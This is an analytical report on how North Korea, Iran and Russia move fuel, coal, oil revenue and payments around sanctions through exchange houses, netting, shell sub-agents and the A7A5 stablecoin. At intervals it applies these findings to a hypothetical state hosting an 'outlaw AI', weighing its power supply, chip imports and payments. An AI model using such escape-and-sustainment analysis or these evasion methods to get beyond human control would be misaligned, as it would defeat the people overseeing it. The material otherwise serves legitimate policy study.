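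Russia hid less than earlier suppliers, letting North Korean-flagged ships into its own port, where satellites could photograph them. But the ships made all 43 voyages to Vostochny with their trackers off, as the BBC's *Satellite images show Russia giving N Korea oil, breaking sanctions* reports, and Moscow did not fully declare the supplies. Go Myong-hyun, a South Korean researcher quoted in the article, thinks North Korea now probably gets better fuel, perhaps in exchange for munitions rather than money. North Korea also no longer has to pay for slow, risky transfers at sea.

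More fuel went by train. IStories' *Leaked Russian Records Reveal Obscure Firms Helping Bust North Korean Oil Sanctions* (2025) reports that customs records show at least 315,000 barrels going from Khasan in Russia to Rajin in 2024. One of the largest exporters was a Vladivostok company registered as a beer seller. Two firms in the Emirates passed on payments from that company's North Korean buyers. Another exporter received tens of millions of rubles in cash deposits.

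The customs records also show that about 40,000 barrels went to Future Electronic Company, which the UN panel had described in 2019 as a front for North Korea's main arms exporter. Supplying that company would break the resolution's conditions even if Russia had stayed within the cap.

The rail shipments and the Open Source Centre's full estimate of 1.3 million barrels by sea come to about 1.6 million barrels, more than three times the cap. That is just over a third of what North Korea imported in 2016, but it excludes any fuel from China and any transfers at sea. The quantity is trivial for Russia. Once Russia, a large producer that borders North Korea, decided to supply it, warnings to traders and insurers could do little to stop the shipments.

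The MSMT's later reports, including *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), contain no comparable study of fuel. Russia may since have become a less reliable supplier. After Ukrainian drones damaged its refineries, it banned exports of petrol and diesel and bought more than 176,000 tonnes of petroleum products from South Korean ports in July and August, according to Ukraine's sanctions commissioner in The Korea Times' *Ukraine says S. Korea exports eased Russia fuel crisis* (2026). That is about as much as North Korean tankers collected at Vostochny in eight months of 2024. It is unclear whether Russia has kept up its deliveries to North Korea during the shortage.

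A state hosting an outlaw AI would have trouble running it on oil. Diesel generators powering a 100-megawatt data centre for a year would burn roughly 1.4 million barrels, nearly three times North Korea's annual cap on refined fuel imports. The host would more likely use coal, gas, hydropower or nuclear power and keep diesel for emergencies, so a limit on refined fuel would leave its lorries and tractors short of fuel long before it shut down the data centre.

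### Coal exports

North Korea pays for some of its imports with coal exports, which the Security Council banned in 2017. In March 2018, for example, the Wise Honest loaded 25,500 tonnes of coal at Nampo and sailed to Indonesia with its AIS transponder off, carrying registration papers from both Sierra Leone and North Korea. The UN Panel of Experts found a contract valuing the cargo at $2.99 million and a $760,000 payment to an Indonesian broker for arranging to move the coal to another ship. Indonesia detained the vessel around 1 April. The ship's documents named a South Korean company as the recipient, but the company denied importing any coal.

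Coal exports seem to have grown again since the UN panel closed. The Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights, a group in Seoul, and British researchers at Data Desk counted 783 large ships in satellite images of five North Korean ports from 2019 and 3,756 in images from 2025, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). The Alliance says that companies tied to the defence ministry run almost the entire coal trade and that the earnings go to the military and security agencies.

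The ship count is weak evidence for coal in particular, because it includes every large cargo ship, whatever it carried, and depends on how often satellites photographed the ports. South Korea's intelligence service estimates that North Korea exported about 1.5 million tonnes of coal in 2025, and suspects that the papers often gave a Russian origin. The UN panel's figure for 2019 was much higher, at 3.7 million tonnes in eight months. The Seoul group calls the 2025 estimate a "bare minimum", since fewer than 40 bulk carriers could have carried that much. Exports have probably recovered from their pandemic low, but the tonnage estimates do not show that they have passed their 2019 level.

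At the Wise Honest's contract price, 1.5 million tonnes of coal would bring in around $175 million before middlemen took their share, enough to buy well over a million barrels of fuel at 2018 prices. Stopping the ships has become harder. In December 2025 the United States asked the sanctions committee to list seven vessels, but China and Russia apparently put the request on hold until mid-June, according to Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

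### The border closure, 2020 to 2023

North Korea closed its borders in January 2020 to keep out COVID-19 and began to reopen them widely only in 2023. The closure cut trade far more than sanctions had. China accounts for almost all of North Korea's recorded trade. Chinese customs recorded trade with North Korea of about $2.8 billion in 2019, $540 million in 2020 and $320 million in 2021, a fall of nearly 90% in two years. Security Council Report cites media reports that trade with China returned to its pre-pandemic level only in 2025.

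Ordinary consumers suffered first. Russia's ambassador in Pyongyang said in early 2021 that flour, cooking oil and sugar had become hard to buy, and the embassy complained of medicine shortages. Factories lacked imported materials and spare parts. In June 2021 Kim Jong Un admitted to a party meeting that the food situation was getting tense.

The UN Panel of Experts found that the closure severely limited smuggling as well as legal trade, and that coal shipments had largely stopped by late July 2020. Fuel imports also fell, but they still seem to have exceeded the cap in both 2020 and 2021. Tankers could unload at offshore buoys with little contact between people, and the government evidently considered fuel worth the risk of infection.

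North Korea also continued its weapons work. According to the panel, it produced fissile material in 2020, kept building a light-water reactor and looked abroad for missile parts. That October it paraded eleven newly developed missile systems. The panel recorded no missile tests between August 2020 and early February 2021, but according to the MSMT report, North Korea resumed intercontinental missile tests in 2022 and launched a solid-fuel intercontinental missile three times in 2023.

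Outsiders could not easily reproduce these conditions. Kim's government chose what to let in, so it could cut off imports to shops and civilian factories while protecting fuel and weapons, the goods a foreign blockade would target. It had also spent decades building reactors, mines and missile factories at home, and could draw on stocks for at least part of the closure.

Even so, the weapons programme continued through three years in which recorded trade with China was far below normal. A state hosting an outlaw AI might keep an existing data centre running through a similar period if it had its own electricity and a stock of spare parts. Expanding the data centre would be much harder, because the host would almost certainly have to import more AI accelerators, whereas North Korea could enrich uranium from its own mines.

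## Iran's exchange houses and the oil revenue they move

Iran kept selling oil for years under American sanctions, but it had trouble bringing the money home. Before the war of 2026, China bought about 1.4 million barrels of discounted Iranian oil a day, roughly 12 per cent of its oil imports. Hindustan Times' *The High-Seas Black Market That Keeps Iran’s Illicit Oil Flowing* cites a US congressional commission's estimate that Iran earned about $31 billion from these sales in 2025. That was around 90 per cent of Iran's oil exports and equal to about 45 per cent of its government's budget.

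The US Energy Information Administration puts Iran's crude sales in 2025 at $48 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Iranian Oil Is Trickling Through the U.S. Blockade of Hormuz*. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, perhaps because nobody outside the trade knows the discounts.

Sanctions have cut most Iranian banks off from foreign ones, so China's refiners cannot wire their oil payments directly to Tehran. They also pay mainly in yuan, which some of Iran's suppliers outside China may not want. Iran therefore spends much of the money abroad, and exchange houses in Iran arrange the payments.

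### One cargo, from Kharg Island to an Iranian importer

American officials have documented the stages of this trade in separate cases, which together show a typical cargo's route. A tanker loads at Kharg Island, Iran's main export terminal, and sails to waters about 45 miles off Malaysia, where it transfers the oil to another ship. Wall Street Journal reporters who went there in May 2026 watched an oil transfer between a sanctioned tanker, the Catalina 7, and a ship whose name was covered with black paint. Sellers then often use forged documents to relabel the oil "Malaysian blend", according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

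The buyer is usually a small independent refinery in China, known as a teapot, which pays a front company. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) collects banks' reports of suspicious payments, and its study *Iranian Shadow Banking* describes how one teapot, Shandong Shengxing Chemical, sent more than $800 million to China Oil and Petroleum Company between March 2020 and January 2023. The Treasury says the recipient was an Iranian front selling Iranian oil.

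An exchange house in Iran controls the front company's bank account abroad. In effect, it keeps a ledger of who in Iran has a claim on which money abroad. When the refinery's yuan arrive, the exchange house credits the Iranian seller and can then use the yuan to pay a foreign supplier on behalf of any customer.

If the supplier wants dollars or dirhams, someone has to convert the yuan first. The Zambian Observer's *US sanctions Iranian exchange houses involved in oil revenue transfers* reports that the US Treasury considers exchange houses critical to Iran for this reason. FinCEN found that the money often goes from a Hong Kong shell company with accounts in mainland China to another shell company in Dubai. When these transfers are in dollars, they pass through correspondent accounts in the United States, usually without the American bank knowing that Iran is involved.

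The last payment goes to the supplier or to a purchasing firm. Between January and May 2024, for example, a Hong Kong shell company sent about $60 million to eight firms in Oman and Qatar that FinCEN suspected of buying technology for Iran. The manufacturer would see only an order and a payment from a Gulf trading company, much as the American chipmakers saw only a buyer in Brooklyn.

### How netting works

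Exchange houses can settle much of Iran's foreign trade without moving money into or out of the country. They match exporters who have money abroad with importers who need it, a practice called netting. Kharon, a research firm that studies sanctioned networks, says Iran's currency traders connect importers and exporters with foreign currencies that local banks cannot obtain.

Suppose an Iranian petrochemical company sells $10 million of its product to a Chinese buyer, who pays an exchange house's front company in Hong Kong. Two Iranian importers then come to the exchange house. One owes $6 million to a machine maker in China, and the other owes $3 million to a rice trader in Dubai. Both pay the exchange house in rials. It tells its front companies to pay the two suppliers, and hands the importers' rials to the exporter. Leaving out fees, its accounts look like this:

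| Step | Rials in Iran | Foreign currency abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese buyer pays the front company | | +$10 million |
| Two importers pay the exchange house | +$9 million worth | |
| Front companies pay the two suppliers | | −$9 million |
| Exchange house pays the exporter | −$9 million worth | |
| Left over | 0 | $1 million, still owed to the exporter |

If Iran exports $10 million of goods and imports $9 million, an exchange house can use the export earnings to pay for the imports without moving money across Iran's border. It can keep the remaining $1 million abroad for the next importer. When Iran wants the money itself, the funds move from Hong Kong to the Emirates and then to Turkey, according to the US government. Intermediaries there convert them into gold and cash and smuggle these out on flights of Mahan Air, an Iranian airline, JNS's *US sanctions Iran-tied shadow banks, sends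 alert on religious charity abuse* reports.

The weak point in the example above is the bank in Hong Kong or Dubai, since inspectors at Iran's border would find nothing to seize. If that bank freezes the front company's account, the exporter loses its money and the importers cannot pay. Netting also depends on exports, because it only moves foreign money from Iranians who have it to Iranians who need it. When exports stop, there is soon no foreign money for the importers to buy.

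The exporter also has to trust whoever controls the account, because its name does not appear on the papers. The US Treasury says the people running these networks have stolen large sums from the Iranian state. The Treasury has an obvious interest in spreading that claim, but the arrangement does make theft easy.

A state hosting an outlaw AI could pay for smuggled chips in the same way, provided its exporters were earning something abroad.

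### Rahbar companies

Iran's sanctioned banks have their own firms for managing foreign payments, called rahbar ("leader" in Persian) companies. Each belongs to one bank's network and serves that bank's customers, whereas an exchange house may serve many banks and traders. The US Treasury says rahbar companies manage thousands of shell companies abroad, which pay for Iranian imports and collect payment for exports.

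Eurasia Review's *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Iran’s Global Shadow Banking Networks* (2026) describes Nesim Baharan, the rahbar company of Bank Sarmayeh. The company works with exchange houses and their front companies to handle payments for its customers, which include large petrochemical companies. Iran's central bank oversees the whole system. A former vice governor of the central bank manages the rahbar company linked to Shahr Bank, according to Business Standard's *US sanctions Iran's 35 'shadow banking' architecture under Op Economic Fury*.

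Iran's central bank closely regulates the country's money changers' society, which has more than 600 member exchange companies, Kharon reports. The US Treasury can sanction a front company in Dubai, but the people who set it up are in Iran, under their government's protection, and can register another.

The exchange houses also try to appear foreign. The Treasury said in 2026 that two exchange-house operators had used citizenship of Dominica and of Saint Kitts and Nevis to hide their Iranian ties while opening companies and bank accounts. A British company, Shuqun Ltd, transferred more than $70 million for Iranian oil in 2024.

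### What FinCEN counted

FinCEN has published two studies of these payments. The first, from October 2025, covers transactions in 2024. Its analysts started with American banks' reports of suspicious activity and with data on certain foreign banks' correspondent payments. They kept only transactions of $500,000 or more whose link to Iran they could corroborate, which left 2,027 worth about $9 billion in total.

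| Type of firm | Sent or received | Share of the total | Main locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely shell companies | About $5 billion | 56% | Hong Kong, Emirates |
| Oil companies | About $4 billion | 44% | Emirates, Singapore |
| Shipping companies | $707 million | 8% | Iraq, Emirates, Hong Kong |
| Investment companies | $665 million | 7% | Britain, Emirates |
| Technology-procurement companies | $413 million | 5% | Oman, Hong Kong, China |

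The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because a transfer from an oil company to a shell company counts under both. Ninety-six per cent of the money involved a firm in Hong Kong, Singapore or the Emirates. 166 companies accounted for 95 per cent of the activity, which suggests that a few large accounts matter much more than the thousands of small shells, at least for payments in dollars.

FinCEN's total is a poor measure of Iran's foreign income. It leaves out payments that banks failed to notice and payments made wholly in yuan without an American bank. It may also include attempted payments and lawful business, because banks can report both as suspicious. The same money could be counted twice if it passed through American accounts on its way to Dubai and again on its way to Oman. The US Treasury says the networks handle tens of billions of dollars' worth of trade a year, so FinCEN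 probably saw only a minority of it.

The second study, published on 23 November 2026, found that about $14.7 billion moved through shadow financial networks between January 2025 and August 2026. The largest routes into the Emirates began at banks in China ($2.6 billion), Singapore ($981 million) and Britain ($922 million), according to JNS's *US government sanctions more than two dozen people, entities* (2026). According to Minfin's *$14,7 млрд через тіньові фінансові мережі* (2026), FinCEN thought the networks' methods had changed little in 2026 but that the volume might have fallen, possibly because some channels had been disrupted.

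The monthly averages for the two periods are almost the same, about $0.75 billion in 2024 ($9 billion in total) and $0.74 billion over the next 20 months ($14.7 billion in total). If the volume fell in 2026, the average for 2025 must have been above $0.74 billion. So the first year of the "maximum pressure" campaign that President Trump announced in February 2025 seems to have made little difference to the dollar payments that banks detected, assuming FinCEN counted in the same way both times.

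The Treasury's largest financial campaign, Operation Economic Outcast, cannot have caused the fall in 2026. It began in late August, after banks had filed the 4,983 reports that FinCEN used, according to L'Identità's *Assedio finanziario all'Iran* (2026). Part of the fall may not be real, because banks often report a payment months later. For its first study, FinCEN used reports filed as late as July 2025 on payments made in 2024, but for the summer of 2026 it had almost no late reports.

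### Oil exports during the war

In 2026 Iran underwent the most severe test of isolation that any of the three states has faced. The strikes began in late February, the naval blockade in April and Operation Economic Outcast on 24 August, so their effects on oil exports can be roughly separated.

| Period in 2026 | Iranian crude, barrels a day | Pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | About 1.4 million, to China alone | Sanctions |
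| March | Nearly 1.9 million | Sanctions and air strikes |
| April | 1.34 million | Blockade from 13 April |
| May | 209,000 to 260,000 | Blockade |
| July | 893,000 loaded | Blockade restored mid-month |
| 1–17 August | 156,000 loaded | Blockade |
| September | Zero, or nearly | Blockade and Operation Economic Outcast |

Gulf News' *Iran oil exports collapse* gives the spring figures, which are estimates by the tanker-tracking firms Vortexa and Kpler. The July and August figures are Kpler's, from Gulf News' *Iran’s oil lifeline is choking*. They cover oil loaded onto ships, some of which may never have left the Gulf. In September, Kpler recorded no Iranian crude exports for the first time since it began tracking them in 2013, according to World Israel News' *Iran exports $1 billion in petroleum products despite US naval blockade* (2026). Vortexa's count reached zero in the second week of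 that month.

In March, despite sanctions and bombing, Iran was still exporting more oil than it had sold to China before the war. Exports then fell by 89 per cent in two months, almost entirely after the blockade began. A week before Operation Economic Outcast started, loadings had again dropped to 156,000 barrels a day. Claire Jungman, Vortexa's maritime risk director, credits the blockade with achieving "what years of sanctions could not" (Shafaq News, *Vortexa*).

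The pause in the blockade early in the summer is a poor test of what sanctions do without warships, because Washington also waived its oil sanctions for part of that time. The years before the war are a better guide, and they suggest that Iran would still be selling more than a million barrels a day if the navy had not blockaded it.

Iran might be loading some oil unseen. MarineLink's *Visible Crude Loadings Halt, Iran's Empty Tankers Remain Idle Since September* (2026) reports that the tracking firm Windward saw no tanker that was still broadcasting its position in the Gulf load oil after 17 September. Nearly half of the Iranian-linked tankers there had stopped broadcasting, but satellite images showed none of those at Kharg's loading terminals between 18 September and 1 November. Windward thought Iran might be storing the oil on land, loading it onto ships that weren't broadcasting between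 satellite passes, or producing less.

A production cut probably explains most of it. *Iranian Crude Transfer and Expanded U.S. Blockade* (thecrudelife, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency put Iran's output at about 1.86 million barrels a day in October, compared with 3.4 million before the war. The October figure is roughly what Iran uses at home. Iran's acting oil minister insisted at the end of November that production was stable.

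Warships could do this because crude oil is bulky and nearly all of Iran's leaves through one strait. AI accelerators worth as much as a supertanker's cargo would fit in a few cargo aircraft, so a navy would be much less useful for keeping them out of a state hosting an outlaw AI. A blockade could still ruin the host if it depended on exporting oil or ore, but not if it earned its money by selling services over the internet.

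The blockade was also part of a war that endangered other countries' shipping. By early December the International Maritime Organization had confirmed at least 147 incidents of damage to vessels in and around the Strait of Hormuz since February, with 26 deaths. Oil exports from Iran's neighbours nevertheless recovered to more than 83 per cent of their pre-war level in November, according to Vortexa's preliminary count in Ghaddar and Adomaitis's *Gulf oil exports edge down in November*. As those supplies return, buyers need Iranian oil less, which probably makes the blockade easier to sustain.

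### What still got out

Iran's crude exports stopped during the blockade, but other products still got out. Kpler counted more than 180 cargoes of cooking gas, refined products, bitumen and petrochemicals, which the Wall Street Journal valued at about $1 billion, or around $150 million a month. The American government estimated that crude sales had brought in about $4 billion a month in 2025.

The trackers' counts of these cargoes differ considerably, partly because they follow ships in different ways. Vortexa counted at least 152 of them. For cooking gas alone, Kpler found at least 45 shipments, Vortexa found 19, and United Against Nuclear Iran, a New York group that campaigns for tighter sanctions, found at least 10 that crossed the blockade line.

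More than a third of the cargoes Kpler tracked ended up in the Emirates, mostly at two ports in Sharjah. Traders also trucked oil into Iraq, where others blended it with Iraqi oil. At least five tankers have taken oil products across the Caspian Sea to Russia since August, and Russia has in turn sent Iran aid during the war. American warships cannot easily reach the Caspian, and the US military set up a task force in November to deal with the land and inland-sea routes.

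Several of the ships were already under American sanctions. The Ujala, which the United States sanctioned in 2024, has delivered Iranian naphtha, a feedstock for petrol, to Sharjah five times since the war began. Two sanctioned gas tankers crossed the blockade line in the last week of November. Another threat from Washington seems to have had little effect on ships like these, which already operated outside the American financial system.

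### What the financial campaign did

According to Legal 500's *Treasury Conducting “Operation Economic Outcast” To Financially Isolate Iran* (2026), the Treasury extended the threat of secondary sanctions to anyone operating in five more sectors of Iran's economy and sanctioned nearly 60 targets on the operation's first day. It also suspended several standing permissions for trade and said it would normally refuse new ones. Money Laundering News reports that in October the Treasury targeted A7, a Russian payments network connected with a ruble stablecoin.

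The measure most relevant to exchange houses is the Treasury's proposal to cut off the five Emirati branches of Banque Misr, an Egyptian bank, from the American banking system. American investigators say the branches handled about $1.8 billion between January 2024 and June 2026 for 103 companies that they suspect of belonging to Iran's network. That would equal about 8 per cent of the total FinCEN counted in its two studies. The ban was not yet in force by late November.

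Such a threat can close a bank, but another bank may take over its business. An Iraqi branch of Iran's Bank Melli closed under American sanctions, and the US government says another bank in Iraq then took over its work. The Emirates have acted against parts of Iran's network this year, but other parts remain. Gulf governments will still be Iran's neighbors after the American campaign ends. Matthew Levitt, a former Treasury official, told the Wall Street Journal that they see no contradiction in closing banks that deal with Iran while quietly placating it.

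The threat had less effect on China. In May its government ordered Chinese firms not to comply with American sanctions on five refineries. China still imported about 1.1 million barrels of Iranian crude a day that month. Very little was leaving Iran, but China could draw on a large stock that Iran had on tankers in Asian waters. China's imports of Iranian crude were the lowest since January 2025, but Kpler attributed the drop to poor refining margins and full fuel tanks.

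When Treasury sanctioned 17 tankers on 8 October, Vortexa had seen no crude leave Iran for about a month, so there was little for the sanctions to stop. Treasury nonetheless said they neutralised the "vast majority" of the fleet Iran uses to export petroleum, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 17 Shadow Fleet Vessels in Crackdown on Iran's Oil Network* (2026). The sanctions may matter more if the blockade ends and those ships look for ports and insurers.

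In November Treasury added that Iran's shadow bankers were increasingly failing to bring export earnings home. This may be true, but there is no independent estimate of how payments have changed since August. Gulf News' *Iran oil exports 'near zero' as US blockade reshapes Gulf trade* reports that on 10 September Iran suspended a 10 per cent charge on foreign vessels carrying its oil and gas. This is one sign that Iran was finding it harder to attract ships. Shipowners had reason to fear both the navy and the Treasury by then, and it is unclear from the suspension which worried them more.

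The US military's claim to have prevented $33 billion of oil exports is at the high end of what is plausible. The blockade had been in force for about 200 days by early December. At March's pace, Iran would have exported some 380 million barrels in that time, so the claim implies a price of about $87 a barrel. Brent, the international benchmark, was near $91 in late November, but Iran usually sold at a discount, and March was an unusually busy month for exports.

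Iran's income also fell later than its exports, because it was selling oil that had left before the blockade. Its oil at sea fell from 192 million barrels in mid-April to about 80 million at the end of August, according to The Maritime Executive's *Iran's Floating Oil Storage Shrinks to Five-Month Supply*. Buyers pay about two months after unloading, and Kpler's analyst expected the receipts to run out early in 2027. Until then, the exchange houses have oil money to match with importers' bills. After that, unless crude exports resume, Iranian importers will compete for the earnings from cooking gas, petrochemicals and the country's other remaining exports.

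## Russia's payments through crypto exchanges and ruble stablecoins

Russia earned far more abroad than Iran after 2022 and could usually find willing sellers, but paying them was harder. Banks in Turkey, the Emirates and China feared secondary sanctions, especially after President Biden's order of December 2023, and began to delay or return Russian payments or drop the customers. RUSI's *The Shadow Crypto Economy Feeding Russia’s War Machine* argues that payment became a weak point in Russia's purchases of high-priority goods, even where the goods could still be shipped.

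Russia tried to ban cryptocurrency before the invasion. It has since backed a payment network that uses cryptocurrency, and Vladimir Putin attended the opening of the network's new headquarters.

### From rubles to a supplier's account

The network, A7, launched a stablecoin called A7A5 in January 2025. Each token is meant to be worth one ruble. Old Vector, a company registered in Kyrgyzstan, issues the tokens against ruble deposits at Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank that finances the arms industry. CVJ.CH's *A7A5* sets out the route of a payment, following an analysis by TRM Labs, a firm that tracks cryptocurrency:

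1. A Russian company deposits rubles at Promsvyazbank and receives A7A5 tokens.
2. It sends the tokens to a counterparty outside Russia over Tron or Ethereum, two public ledgers that record transfers without a bank.
3. The counterparty swaps them for USDT on Grinex, an exchange registered in Kyrgyzstan. USDT is a dollar stablecoin that traders in many countries accept, issued by a company called Tether.
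4. The counterparty pays the supplier in USDT or changes it into local currency first.

No correspondent bank handles the payment between countries, so none can refuse it. But the rubles are still at Promsvyazbank, and the swap creates no dollars. The payment can go through only if someone will trade USDT for A7A5, perhaps because they need rubles to pay a debt in Russia. In this respect the token works much like the ledger of an Iranian exchange house.

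### Garantex and its successor

Russians were changing rubles into stablecoins long before A7A5 existed. The largest exchange for this was Garantex, which operated from a Moscow skyscraper and served both ordinary traders and criminals. The United States sanctioned it in 2022, but it stayed in business for another three years.

In March 2025 American and European authorities seized Garantex's servers and web domains and froze more than $26 million. American prosecutors also charged two of its administrators with conspiring to launder money. Garantex's staff, technology and customers then moved to Grinex. According to the US Treasury, the ruble stablecoin A7A5 helped those customers recover money they had lost access to in the seizure.

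The United States sanctioned Grinex, Old Vector and three A7 companies that August. The managers of the A7A5 token then reportedly cancelled most of the tokens in wallets linked to Grinex and issued the same amount to a new wallet. The new tokens had no transaction history connecting them to the old wallets.

Still, the seizure did some damage. RUSI finds that successors such as Grinex are smaller than Garantex was and deal mostly with Russians and services close to Russia, whereas Garantex had customers across the wider crypto market.

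### A7 mostly hides from banks

A7 is best known for its token, but much of its business goes through ordinary banks. Ilan Shor, a fugitive Moldovan politician convicted of stealing $1 billion from three banks, set up A7 in 2024 with Promsvyazbank. The British National Crime Agency's *A7 Sanctions Evasion Mechanism* (2026) explains that A7's customers usually buy a promissory note inside Russia. A shell company abroad, which investigators call a sub-agent, then pays the supplier from its own bank account and attaches a false invoice, so no bank sees a transfer from Russia.

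People in Russia control the sub-agents. They give the companies websites and email addresses, and disguise their internet connections so that they appear to be in the same country as the bank.

A7 first relied on Kyrgyzstan. By one estimate, about $8 billion had passed through a single Kyrgyz trading company by April 2025, ten months before the company was liquidated. By August 2025, 78 per cent of A7's transactions went through what FinCEN calls Chinese jurisdictions, and A7 has since opened offices in Nigeria and Zimbabwe. FinCEN found that by June 2026 A7's sub-agents had accounts at about 435 institutions in at least 83 countries, according to National Law Review's *Targeting Iran Finance, Treasury Sanctions Russia-Linked Sanctions Evasion A7 Network*. FinCEN also found that A7 uses digital tokens to move value when bank channels are restricted.

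Many of the banks that A7 uses would presumably refuse its payments if they knew who was behind them. Banks fear secondary sanctions as much as before, but that fear has no effect on a bank that thinks it is serving a trading company in Hong Kong.

A7 has smaller competitors. Exved, a payment agent linked to people from Garantex, takes an importer's rubles in Russia and has an offshore company pay the supplier in cryptocurrency or local currency, under contracts that do not mention Russia. For Peutherer's *‘There will be no trace’* (2026), undercover reporters posed as drone sellers and asked a broker on Telegram how Moscow could pay them. He offered several companies across Europe whose directors were not Russian.

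### The measures, and what still operates

Western governments at first sanctioned one exchange at a time. Since 2025 they have targeted the whole network, according to *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia* (Polish Institute of International Affairs, 2026).

| | Main measures |
|---|---|
| United States | Sanctions on Garantex (2022), then on Grinex, Old Vector and A7 companies (August 2025); the whole A7 network named a transnational criminal organisation (October 2026) |
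| European Union | Sanctions on Garantex (February 2025); ban on all A7A5 transactions (October 2025); ban on dealing with any Russian or Belarusian crypto provider, in the 20th sanctions package (April 2026) |
| Britain | Sanctions on Garantex (2022), then on Grinex and Old Vector; extended to the A7 network and several more exchanges (May 2026) |

In June 2026 the European Commission announced a 21st sanctions package, which would for the first time allow the EU to ban crypto services from an entire third country. In July the EU listed two A7 companies, the head of A7A5 and a deputy chairman of Promsvyazbank, according to The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor’s Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026).

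The American measure most likely to hurt A7 may not be in force yet. FinCEN has proposed barring American financial institutions from handling transfers that involve the sub-agents, and would send banks a confidential list of their names. Without the list, a bank has to recognise a sub-agent from its behaviour. Legal 500's *When Sanctions Evasion Becomes An AML Problem* (2026) reports that FinCEN still described the measure as a proposal on 12 October and that the public could comment until 4 November.

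A7 was still operating in October. The day after the American announcement, it denied working with Iran and said its payment services were continuing without interruption, according to PJ Media's *U.S. Targets A7 Network Over Alleged Role in Iran Sanctions Evasion* (2026). A7 had reason to say this even if it were untrue, but 435 banks could hardly have found and closed its accounts within a day.

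Reports conflict on whether sanctions have weakened the ruble stablecoin A7A5. In late July the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal reported that trading in the token had fallen by 96 per cent under Western sanctions. A month earlier, CoinGeek's *Will Iran follow Russia’s stablecoin-sanctions playbook?* had described a study by the blockchain security firm CertiK, which found that the number of A7A5 holders rose from 13,000 in February 2025 to 29,000 in May 2026, with no visible change after any round of sanctions.

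Both could be true. A wallet counts as a holder even if its owner can no longer find a buyer for the tokens. CertiK's data also stop in May, when the EU's 20th package was only starting to apply. Trading is the better measure for an importer, because a supplier is unlikely to want payment in A7A5. Some of the lost trading may also have moved to exchanges that nobody has yet connected with A7.

### What the headline volumes measure

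Reports on Russia's crypto payments often give totals of around $100 billion. Several organisations have published such totals, but they measured different things.

| Figure | Period | Whose figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| $158 billion | 2025 | TRM Labs | Crypto volume linked to sanctions, most of it Russian |
| Over $110 billion | A7A5's first year | CertiK | Transfers of A7A5 on public ledgers |
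| $91.5 billion | To January 2026 | A7 | Payments that A7 says it processed, by bank or in crypto |
| Over $17 billion | January 2025 to June 2026 | FinCEN | Transactions by A7's sub-agents |
| $9.3 billion | Four months to mid-2025 | British government | A7A5 moved through one exchange |

TRM's figure is the broadest and includes A7A5, the A7 network, Garantex and Grinex, so it may count the same money more than once as it passes between them. PISM adds that the total was high partly because A7 came under sanctions that year and analysts had identified more of its wallets. Some of the increase was therefore existing business that TRM had not previously counted as sanctions-related.

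CertiK added up one token's transfers. Such a total can be very different from the value of any goods traded, as the smallest figure in the table, $9.3 billion in four months, shows. Only about $156 million of A7A5 was in circulation in mid-2025, so each token had to change hands about 60 times on average, or once every two days, to reach that figure.

A single purchase can account for several of those transfers. Suppose a Russian firm buys machine parts for $1 million. Old Vector issues tokens to the firm, which sends them to a payment agent. The agent moves them to an exchange, a trader there buys them, and the trader returns them to Old Vector for rubles. The ledger shows $5 million of transfers, but Russia has imported only $1 million of parts. Other transfers involve no goods, such as when an exchange shifts tokens between its own wallets or a trader buys and sells for profit.

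Russia imports roughly $280 billion of goods a year, or about $93 billion in four months. If each payment took five transfers, which is only a guess, the $9.3 billion in transfers would have paid for less than $1.9 billion of goods, about 2 per cent of imports. Even if every transfer had been a separate purchase, the share would have been only 10 per cent.

On the busiest day, Christmas Day 2025, $1.7 billion of A7A5 moved on Tron, according to CertiK. That is more than twice what Russia imports on an average day, which makes the volume even harder to explain by trade.

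A7's own total is close to CertiK's, but it is meant to be a total of payments, most of which may never have involved the token. The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web Used by Iran* (2026) says A7's total would equal about 13 per cent of Russia's foreign trade in 2025, exports included. A7 has good reason to exaggerate, since it is advertising to nervous customers. FinCEN's $17 billion is less than 2 per cent of trade over the same 18 months, but investigators probably missed many sub-agents. The true share is likely somewhere within this very wide range.

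### Rubles, yuan and barter

Most of Russia's trade does not need crypto tokens. According to the Bank of Russia, rubles now cover roughly half of payments for imports, and yuan and other currencies of countries outside the coalition cover most of the rest. Small banks with no American business to lose and foreign branches of Russian banks can handle these payments.

However, the currency of a payment does not show the route the money took. When an importer buys one of A7's promissory notes in rubles, the statistics may count it as an ordinary ruble payment, even though a shell company later pays the supplier in dollars. The shares of the different methods therefore overlap. A reasonable guess is that direct payments in rubles and yuan account for most of the trade, payment agents for between a few per cent and a tenth or more, and A7A5 for a few per cent at most. Some importers also pay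 in USDT without using A7A5, but nobody has a good count of those payments.

Barter is probably the smallest of these payment methods. Reporters have found individual deals, such as Russian wheat for Chinese cars, but a company that needs a particular microchip will rarely find a dealer who wants the goods it has to trade.

### If dollar stablecoins were closed to Russia

Tether can freeze USDT in any wallet. Reports of how much it froze in the Garantex case range from $23 million to $28 million. But Tether has to know which wallets to freeze, and investigators who trace tokens on the ledger often cannot identify the owners. Shutting Russia out completely would also require action against the informal brokers who exchange USDT for cash in places like Dubai.

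If governments and Tether managed it anyway, A7A5 would lose most of its use abroad. A foreign holder would own a claim on rubles at a sanctioned bank, which is useful only to someone with bills to pay in Russia. Some substitutes exist. CertiK describes paper notes that A7A5 users can exchange for local cash through a Telegram bot, and PISM says Russians increasingly use Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides transaction amounts and addresses. But Monero's price fluctuates, so suppliers who accept it take on a price risk they wouldn't have with USDT.

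Closing the token would probably reduce Russia's total imports very little. It would mainly affect the buyers whom banks are most likely to refuse, including buyers of drone parts and other dual-use goods. They would have to rely more on A7's sub-agents and similar companies, so closing those companies' bank accounts would matter more than closing the token.

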